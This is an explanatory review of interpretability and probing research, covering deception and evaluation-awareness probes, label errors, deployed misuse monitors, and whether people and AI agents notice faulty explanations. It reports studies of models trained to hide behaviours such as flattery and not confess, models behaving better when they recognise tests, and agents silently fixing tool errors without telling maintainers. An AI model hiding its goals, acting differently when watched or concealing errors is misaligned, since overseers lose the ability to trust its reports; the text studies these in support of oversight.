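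*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) retested this probe and several others. The researchers had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone showed which answers were false. The researchers then put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

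They also tested whether the probes confused truth with obedience. In this test, the model had to answer questions such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training examples | Prompt gives away the label | Same prompt for both answers | True answer breaks an instruction |
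|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 86.2% | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 90.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 94.1% | 81.9% | 39.3% |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 90.6% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple facts, some with an order to answer wrongly | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100% |

An AUC near zero means the probe almost always ranked the false answer as more truthful. The fourth probe did worst in the bracket test, but its results barely changed when both answers followed the same prompt, so someone who ran only the same-prompt test would have trusted it.

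The last row is the researchers' own probe, which transferred well. Its training set had only simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. In some examples, the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly, which broke the usual link between telling the truth and following instructions. The training set had no role-playing characters, but the probe still reached an AUC of at least 90% on the role-play tests with all three models. Its perfect score in the bracket test is less surprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training set to remove that confound.

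Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly in the bracket test and in two similar tests, but its AUC was 17.1% when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The role-play results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone could object that a flat-earther character who calls the Earth flat is sincere, so a probe that tracks that character's belief is working correctly. The researchers reply that users see the same false claim either way. The bracket test has no characters, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

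Writing style is another possible confound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model in which changing only the style reduced probes to guessing, and training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Their best all-purpose probe improved AUC by 3.2 points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 10.8. The second figure is an upper limit, because they chose those probes after seeing the results.

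### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so researchers have built probes for test awareness. They often train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four answers marked A to D, and a probe may learn to detect the layout instead of test awareness.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova also used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as test items without the usual layout. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

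| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue-benchmark lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the layout. Length can't explain its original score, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Machine-written text can't explain the errors either. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote ordinary requests in an academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of those as tests.

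The evidence that the second probe learned to detect tests is weaker. All of its ordinary requests, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the test items came from other datasets. The probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter instead, and Devbunova could not rule this out because the held-out prompts came from the same sources. A stricter check would use user requests and test questions from collections not used in training.

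An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), compared its probes with baselines that used prompt length or special tokens. A length baseline could not have revealed the fault Devbunova found. Devbunova trained new probes on different examples and did not retest the earlier ones, so the earlier probes may or may not have the same fault.

One solution is to match the examples more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, which differed only in whether the wording suggested a test. The result may still depend on that wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) placed identical tasks inside several announcements of a test. Probe directions from different announcements were far less alike than directions from the same announcement with different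 tasks. Changing the announcement also reversed a published result about how test awareness changes with model size.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Label errors can also distort a probe, and probing has exposed some of them. CoLA is an established collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with CoLA's labels. Reading the disputed sentences showed that many labeled grammatical were not. An ordinary linear probe trained on CoLA's labels also identified such mislabeled sentences.

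The majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label for 25% of 1,000 random sentences, which gives an estimate of the labels' error rate. CoLA's makers had earlier found 13% disagreement between the labels and native speakers' judgements. The true error rate is uncertain, because the three models may share mistakes and grammaticality is sometimes a matter of opinion.

Even if only 13% of the labels were wrong, the lower figure, a perfect grammar detector would score 87%, and a probe that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the errors. Nobody seems to have published a similar count of label errors in the main datasets used for deception or misuse probes, though Von Klinski and colleagues did check every question and answer in their role-play dataset by hand.

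### Probes in deployed systems

Several developers now use probes to monitor public models. Google DeepMind has deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse, according to Kramár and colleagues. Anthropic uses a probe on Claude's activations to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is also deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time. OpenAI monitors the activations of two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. As the companies describe them, these probes detect dangerous requests or answers, not deception or test awareness.

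Some probes more complex than a linear one also depend on their training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 80 harmless ones score −1, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags the prompt. With the same 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average is about −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag it. They developed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, which improved results on long prompts. They still needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

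They also recommend letting a probe decide the clear cases and a language model judge the ones the probe is uncertain about. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. The combination can't correct errors the probe makes confidently, because those cases never reach the language model.

Training labels for these probes often come from other AI systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 whose labels were scores from another classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI trained entirely on a language model's labels. The language model divides each conversation into passages and labels them separately. This avoids one confound, since labelling a whole conversation as harmful would train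 the probe to classify the assistant's refusals as harmful too.

The Beam probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations during calibration. But the same labelling process supplied the test labels, so the figure measures how often the probe agrees with the language model. The test also excluded passages that the process couldn't clearly label, which probably included many of the hardest cases. If the language model regularly mistook legitimate security testing for an attack, the probe would learn to do the same, and the test would count its false alarms as correct detections. Security experts could measure such errors by labelling a sample of the passages, including the unclear ones, without seeing the model's verdicts.

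## Can the people doing oversight notice an inherited distortion?

Researchers found most of the distortions described so far by comparing two explanations of the same model, or by running a test with a known answer. Someone who oversees a model usually has one explanation and nothing to compare it with. To deal with an inherited distortion, they have to notice that the explanation is wrong, trace the error to the tool's data rather than the model, and work out which conclusions to withdraw.

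Several experiments have tested something close to noticing an inherited distortion, but no published experiment seems to have planted a fault in a tool's data and measured whether anyone found it. The evidence on tracing a distortion to the dataset comes from cases in which researchers checked their own tools' output. Nobody seems to have tested whether people withdraw the right conclusions.

### How well do people read concept explanations?

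Ramaswamy and colleagues, who compared explanations from ADE20K and Pascal, also tested how well people use concept-based explanations. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each ten photographs. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph, then chose which of four scenes the model had predicted. A separate group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

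| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not tested | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing the scene at random would give 25% accuracy. The concept explanations did 4.8 points better than the example pictures, but with about 31 people per group and large differences between individuals, that gap could easily be chance. Most participants preferred explanations with 32 concepts or fewer, and only 6% chose 64, whereas the usual bird models have 112 concepts.

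For the concept explanations, the researchers treated the scene that scored highest given the concepts a participant had ticked as that participant's answer. They used only pictures for which the dataset's own labels led to the model's answer, so someone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would have scored 100%. Participants scored lower because they missed some concepts or ticked wrong ones. Someone who overlooks two in five of the concepts in a picture is unlikely to notice that one of its labels is wrong.

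The study didn't test that directly, because participants never saw an explanation that disagreed with the model. It also treated the labels as correct. If a picture was labelled "chair" but had no chair in it, a participant who rightly left the box empty would have been scored as missing a chair. The participants were lay people, although the researchers expect experience with machine learning to make little difference to recognising objects.

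### Do people see through explanations of wrong answers?

People tend to believe an answer that comes with an explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Across four explanation methods, participants believed 66% to 76% of correct predictions, but also 54% to 67% of wrong ones.

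In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one. With Grad-CAM, which highlights the important parts of a picture, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

A heatmap may accurately show why a model made a wrong prediction. The HIVE results therefore suggest that explanations do little to make people suspicious, not that people miss errors in the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the study for hiding numbers that two of the four methods use to reach their answers. That objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

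In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made explanations wrong by known amounts. Their simulated AI sorted graphs into two classes, with a highlight meant to show which stretch of the graph had decided each case. The highlight overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the 200 participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs. The 70% and 55% groups did worse than the 100% group, while the comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive.

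Participants' confidence that they understood the AI matched their actual accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that an overseer's sense of having understood a model is unreliable when the explanation is faulty. Participants also got feedback during the practice rounds, which people reading neuron names rarely get.

Baer and colleagues review earlier experiments that used plainly wrong explanations. In one, people who received these explanations classified birds less accurately, and non-experts' accuracy dropped most. In another, people who had worked with wrong explanations of architectural styles were worse at recognising the styles afterwards without help. So people don't reliably discount wrong explanations, even when they contradict what people can see.

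### Does a warning help?

A hospital might use a model that recognises arthritis partly by a tag that one clinic prints on its X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find such a fault. In their user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups that such signals might be present.

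Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

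The explanations lowered the rating of the faulty models from 4 to the neutral 3. But only the group with TCAV scores clearly rejected a faulty model, and only when warned. Warnings also lowered the rating of sound models in two of the four groups, so telling overseers to be suspicious can have a downside.

A separate test on hand X-rays helps explain the result. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the concept "tag", TCAV showed that a model relied on a hospital tag. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty model's scores were indistinguishable from a sound model's, and nothing in the results indicated that a concept was missing. Heatmaps, by contrast, often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it.

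*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal correlations nobody suspected. But it proposes a way to score the methods, which is different from testing what a person reading the explanations would notice.

In all these tests, the fault was in the model, and participants knew they were judging a model. To notice an inherited distortion, they would also have had to doubt the tool. That is probably harder, because they were given the tool to find the model's faults.

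### Why a wrong explanation can look right

People notice a neuron explanation when it is strange. If a tool explained a neuron in a bedroom classifier as "submarine", someone would probably look at the pictures. They would accept "pillow", even if the right answer was "bed". Stereotyped words are also easy to accept, because a reader who expects a model to link nurses with women has little reason to question an explanation that contains the link.

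Suppose a tool names 1,000 neurons and gets 100 wrong. Of the wrong names, 80 look plausible and 20 look odd. Another 45 names look odd but are correct, because networks do learn surprising things. An overseer who checks every odd name will inspect 65 neurons and correct 20 errors. This lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8%, and the 80 remaining errors all look plausible.

The overseer usually sees the name, perhaps with a score, but not the labels or captions behind it. As the dataset swap showed, a wrong name can score well. Extra detail may even increase trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll and Havens (2026) showed participants a model's predictions of who would pass the bar exam. Adding accurate but largely irrelevant information made participants more likely to rate a plainly discriminatory model as fair.

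Misleading explanations can have a larger effect. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. The 41 participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they received a misleading explanation. The experimenters designed that explanation to deceive, whereas an inherited distortion would hide a model's bias by accident.

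Professional experience may not help people notice an inherited distortion. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially the widely used ones. It adds that someone who has spent a long time building a model is more inclined to accept an explanation that matches their existing beliefs.

### What happens when people look at the data?

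People can catch these errors when they have the pictures and a reason to look. SpLiCE's developers checked two of its findings by opening the pictures. They confirmed "swimwear" for CIFAR-100's class "woman" but rejected "doll" for ImageNet's kimonos because every kimono picture showed a real person. La Rosa and Gilpin also looked at the pictures to trace the "trade name" error to a missing label.

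In each case, the people checking understood the tool well and could see the pictures it had used. These are also successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often such checks fail. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for example, cites a study in which people missed serious problems in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of forum posts, even after seeing many of a model's mistakes.

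Tracing an error to its source often requires data that the overseer cannot get. The kimono pictures are enough to show that "doll" is wrong, but finding out why would require searching the captions that CLIP learned from. OpenAI never released the captions for its original CLIP, and LAION's have gaps because of withdrawals and dead links.

Some of the data is illegal or distressing to inspect. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, whatever the reason, so an ordinary auditor can't open suspect pictures to check whether their captions fit. Digital fingerprints, which Thiel used on LAION-5B, can identify a known illegal picture, but not a caption from which CLIP learned a false association. Hateful captions are usually legal to read, but someone would have to read thousands of them, including descriptions of sexual violence. This can be so distressing that a small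 audit team may reasonably decide against it.

After tracing an error, an overseer still has to decide which findings to withdraw. In the earlier example, the "female" concept vector was trained on pictures of women in aprons, so the finding that the classifier relies on sex to recognise aprons has lost its support, although it could still be true. Every other result from that vector is also doubtful. A direct measurement of how often the classifier misclassifies men and women would stand, because it never used the vector. If the fault lies in CLIP, it may affect explanations of many unrelated models. An organisation could find all the affected explanations only if it had recorded which dataset and helper model produced each one.

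### Professional and AI auditors

The best evidence on expert auditors comes from an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. They could use techniques such as sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data and conversations with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. So skilled auditors can find a fault hidden in a model, at least in this case. But nobody had put a fault in their tools, so the exercise did not test whether they would notice one. Having several kinds of evidence would probably also have made a single wrong label less harmful.

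AI agents now do some of the oversight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes agents that choose when to use probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to confess them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Using only conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Giving it descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents helped little overall.

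The descriptions did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts without the descriptions and in 8 of 16 with them. It noticed descriptions that mentioned regulation, then asked the model about the subject until the bias appeared. Because the agent checked the lead, a wrong description would probably have wasted its time rather than led to a false finding. But a misleading tool can waste a lot of time. When the researchers gave the agent a way to push the models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

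In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The researchers had already tried each change, so they knew the answers. Agents that could also read descriptions of the model's active latents did no better than agents that saw only the conversation, and two other tools that read activations didn't help either. Some of the tools' outputs led agents to the right answer, but others misled them.

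A correct description can mislead by pointing to something irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents accept bad labels. It is still relevant to current practice because Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Karvonen and colleagues advise readers to treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone.

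### Do AI agents question their tools?

The evidence is more direct for ordinary tools than for interpretability tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results that 14 AI models received from web searches, code and other AI agents. The models repeated a plausible wrong answer from a search 68.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the search returned the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor. Plausible errors are therefore much harder for AI models to catch too.

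Knowing the right answer gave the models only limited protection. They still repeated the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without a search. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 33% to 40%. An agent reading a latent's description has less protection, because it has no prior knowledge of what the latent does.

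Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which agents received a wrong result from a calculator and used a different value, often the right one, without mentioning the error. The user gets a good answer, but whoever maintains the tool doesn't learn about the fault. An audit agent could easily do the same with a bad label. Telling models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools that Yang and colleagues tested.

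Agents can also correct labels if they can run experiments. In a forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that they checked automatic descriptions of 50 latents by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Only two were factually wrong, while the others had faults such as being too narrow or unreadable. An agent that could write its own test sentences improved several. For example, it found that a latent described as responding to the word "on" responded to words about television.

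The automatic scoring rated the experts' careful descriptions lower than the original automatic ones, with averages of 67.6% and 83.8%. For one latent, the description "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at predicting which sentences activated it, while a fuller description that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better, but they set the criteria themselves. If they are right, an auditor who used the score to settle a disagreement would often keep the worse description.

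Published labels can also fail a new test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent investigate attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. On 150 examples from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The agent was not checking the published label, so the result doesn't show that it would have rejected the label if it had been. The model behind the agent also showed signs of having memorised published findings for at least one task, so it could repeat an old error from memory.

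*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes using agents to recheck whole collections of latent descriptions, such as those on the public site Neuronpedia. Agents could check far more descriptions than people could read, but the agents would need test texts from outside the corpus used to produce those descriptions.

### An experiment that would test detection directly

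A direct test needs some models with real biases and some tools with faulty data. Without both, participants could score well by always blaming the model or always blaming the tool. The apron example gives four combinations:

| Does the classifier rely on sex? | Are the "female" pictures full of aprons? | Likely TCAV result | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High | Keep the conclusion |
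| No | Yes | High | Withdraw it |
| Yes | Yes | High | Suspend it and collect new evidence |
| No | No | Low | Accept that the tool found no reliance |

The experimenters would first establish what each classifier relies on without using TCAV, for example by changing the people in the pictures while keeping the aprons. Participants would then see the TCAV results and decide whether each conclusion was justified, whether any fault lay in the model or the concept pictures, and which further conclusions on a list to withdraw. Some would see only the scores, and others could also open the concept pictures. As in the study of dog breeds, only half would receive a warning. The experimenters should count false alarms as well as detections, because otherwise a participant who distrusted every result would score well.

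A study would need about 90 people per group to show that access to the pictures raised detection from 30% to 50%, if each person judged one faulty result. Recruiting that many is easy with paid volunteers but difficult with professional auditors, who would each have to judge several cases. AI agents could take the same test thousands of times. Their results would be useful because agents already do audits, but they couldn't replace the human results.

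## Which checks can tell a fault in the tool's data from a fact about the model?

Suppose a company uses a neural network to score job applications from 0 to 100. An auditor runs a naming tool on the network, with 1,000 biographies from the web as the probe dataset, and the tool labels one neuron "woman". The network may detect an applicant's sex, or the label may come from a skew in the biographies. Five checks help separate these possibilities, though none is enough alone.

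In this invented example, the neuron responds to career breaks. There are 500 biographies about women and 500 about men. The neuron is active on exactly the 100 that mention a career break, of which 90 are about women and 10 about men. The vocabulary has no term for a career break. The tool scores each word by IoU, so "woman" gets 90 ÷ (500 + 100 − 90) ≈ 0.18 and "man" gets 10 ÷ (500 + 100 − 10) ≈ 0.02.

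### Change the biographies, then the word list

The first check is to keep the model fixed and change the probe dataset, as in the swap of ADE20K for Pascal. Suppose a second collection also has 500 women and 100 career breaks, but half of the breaks belong to men. "Woman" no longer outscores "man", because both score 50/550 ≈ 0.09. If the neuron detected women, it would be active on all 500 of them, and "woman" would score 1 in both collections.

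A neuron's label may stay the same on a second dataset and still be wrong, because two collections of web biographies can easily share a skew. If the label changes, the reason may be that the neuron responds to several things.

The auditor can also measure how far the biographies differ from real job applications. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations which of two datasets an example came from. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the distance between the datasets as

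d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance between two datasets is 0 when a classifier can only guess which dataset an example came from, and 2 when it makes no mistakes. In tests on pictures of simple shapes, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors that concept detectors made when moved from one dataset to another. Calculating it doesn't require concept labels for the job applications. But a large distance is only a warning, since biographies and applications also differ in layout and length.

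The second check is to change the vocabulary. If the auditor adds "career break", that term scores 1 and replaces "woman". This works only if somebody thinks of the right term, so it helps to read the biographies that activate the neuron and look for anything they share besides sex. A longer vocabulary also produces more accidental matches, so the auditor should test the winning term on new biographies. This follows Oikarinen and colleagues' advice to keep the data for evaluating an explanation separate from the data that produced it.

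### Relabel a random sample by hand

A helper model may have labelled a biography "woman" just because it mentioned childcare. People who have seen neither the labels nor the activations can check this by labelling a random sample. If the tool picks a different word when it uses their labels, the helper's labels were at fault. In this example, their labels would match the helper's, so the likely causes are the skew and the missing term.

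The sample has to include biographies that don't activate the neuron. Many evaluations show people only the strongest examples and ask whether the explanation fits. As Oikarinen and colleagues show, this measures only the share of active examples that contain the concept. "Woman" would score 90% and "person" 100%, although the neuron is inactive for 410 of the 500 women and 900 of the 1,000 people. Mixing the strongest examples with an equal number of random ones doesn't solve the problem. Correlation, one of the most reliable scores in their tests, could no longer reliably detect overly general explanations on such a sample.

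### Run the tool on an untrained network

The fourth check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the tool again. The randomized network has learned nothing about applicants, so if the tool still labels as many neurons "woman", with equally high scores, a high score is not evidence that the hiring network learned to detect women.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. The automatic description scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. The scores fell to about the level of guessing only when the researchers fed the model fresh noise for each occurrence of a word. This suggests that latents from the random models tracked individual words, as in Gerasimov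 and colleagues' untrained GPT-2. The random models' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas the trained models' latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

Other measures separate the two cases better. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only a slight advantage for trained models in automatic description scores, but a clear one on most tests that use labelled concepts. With any measure, this check tests the score rather than the label. A neuron in a random network may really respond to the word "she", and "woman" would then be a reasonable description of it.

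Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the tool instead of the model. In one version, each latent's output vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The vectors were less random than this limit suggests. It left a lot of room for learning, because a vector can meet it and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point.

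### Change the concept and watch the model

The fifth check measures the hiring network's behaviour directly. The auditor takes 200 real applications and changes only the names and pronouns, from male to female. Suppose the average score changes by 0.2 points and the neuron doesn't react. The auditor then adds a career break to each application, which activates the neuron and lowers the average score by 6 points. When the auditor holds the neuron at its usual inactive level, the same break lowers the average by only 1 point. Most of the penalty for career breaks therefore depends on the neuron.

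The last step alone would not have justified the name "career break", because switching off a neuron has the same effect whatever the neuron is called. Forcing a neuron to an artificial value can also mislead. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may put the network in a state that real inputs never produce. Using a value seen in real applications reduces this risk.

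Interventions need a random comparison too. Paulo and colleagues found that random features had uninterpretable effects on a language model's output, even in late layers, which is reassuring for anyone who finds a clear effect. Korznikov and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they tested whether swapping latents could make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. Autoencoders with completely random output vectors scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. But the test learns which of tens of thousands of latents to swap, so it can find a useful combination even when single latents mean little, whereas an auditor testing one named neuron can't search for combinations.

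These results would separate the two explanations of the hiring neuron:

| Check | The neuron detects women | The neuron detects career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Use biographies in which men take half the breaks | "Woman" keeps its high score | "Woman" loses its lead |
| Add "career break" to the vocabulary | "Woman" stays | "Career break" replaces it |
| Label a random sample by hand | Active for nearly all women | Inactive for most women |
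| Change male names and pronouns to female | The neuron becomes active | The neuron doesn't react |
| Add a break to a man's application | The neuron doesn't react | The neuron becomes active |

A result in the middle column suggests a fact about the model, and one in the right-hand column suggests a fault in the tool's data. If the neuron reacts to both changes in the applications, the label "woman" is incomplete rather than false.

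The model may still be biased after the label is corrected. If applicants resembled the people in the biographies, 18% of women and 2% of men would lose 6 points for a career break, and women would score about 1 point lower than men on average. The network might also detect sex through other neurons, so the company should check whether changing names affects the final score even when this neuron doesn't react.

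### Can a faithful explanation have the wrong name?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. Kumar and Ahuja measure this for methods that discover concepts without labels. They multiply each concept's score by its stated importance, add up the results for each class, and convert the totals into probabilities. They then compare these with the model's own probabilities:

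error = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and p̂ᵢ is the probability calculated from the explanation. If the model gives two classes 90% and 10% and the explanation gives them 60% and 40%, the error is 0.3.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measure on a perfect explanation made from the model's own weights, which had an error of 0. Randomising the importances raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concept vectors as well raised it to 0.883. An older measure still gave a perfect score after the first change, because it ignored the importances. Among seven explanation methods for an object classifier, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. Another method reproduced the model's top answer 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, though the errors varied widely.

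The measure covers only a network's final layer and doesn't use concept names. Renaming "career break" to "woman" would not change the error, so a good result cannot rule out that the name carries a distortion from the dataset.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compare concepts with their true values instead. Their main test of post-hoc concept bottleneck models used artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. These are some of the results:

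| Source of the concept training data | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with a learned classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures labelled by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| Task pictures with 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |

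The correct rule computes the answer from the concepts' intended meanings. A learned classifier can compensate for concepts that mean something else, so its perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a fault. On CIFAR-100, even random concept vectors gave accuracy close to that of the same number of meaningful ones.

The table also shows why the pattern of errors matters. Random errors can cancel out during training, but a labeller that marks "boat" whenever an image contains water trains the model on the wrong concept. Random errors don't always cancel out, though. In Park and colleagues' experiments on birds, randomly flipping labels greatly reduced accuracy. Grounding DINO would probably do better on photographs, because shapes on a white background are unlike its training images.

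### Compare the dataset with the model

If an association appears in the tool's data but not in the model's training data, the tool is the more likely source. In the hiring example, the auditor could compare how often women and men have career breaks in the company's past applications. If the rates are equal, the network had little chance to learn a link between breaks and women, so the link most likely came from the biographies.

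Researchers have made such comparisons for CLIP. For Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, software labelled the perceived gender of people in nearly 200 million picture regions. For words such as "sailor", the researchers then calculated the share of women among pictures that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions. They compared this share with CLIP's bias, measured as

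(average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation

A linear fit from the first quantity to the second explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures of people the researchers used to test CLIP. The figure was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. The researchers did not retrain CLIP on altered data, so this strong correlation does not prove cause. Their results for race were inconclusive. An auditor could still use the counts to decide which labels to check first when a tool relies on a CLIP model trained on this dataset.

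A tool called BAGEL makes a similar comparison inside image classifiers. In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) count how often a concept such as "snow" appears in each class, then train a linear probe to detect the concept in each layer. The tool marks an association as specific to the model if the probe's average prediction for a class is at least 0.5 and the true frequency is lower.

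That default cut-off can give misleading results because the researchers weight examples with and without the concept equally in training. A probe that learned nothing would therefore predict about 0.5 for every picture, and a concept present in 10% of a class could look like a bias the model had added.

### The auditing tool has training data too

*ConceptScope* looks for bias in image datasets using a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet pictures. Each latent stands for a visual concept. To test whether a concept is essential to a class, the method hides the part of the picture where the latent is active, then shows only that part, and measures how well CLIP matches each version to the class name. It flags a non-essential concept as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the average for non-essential concepts.

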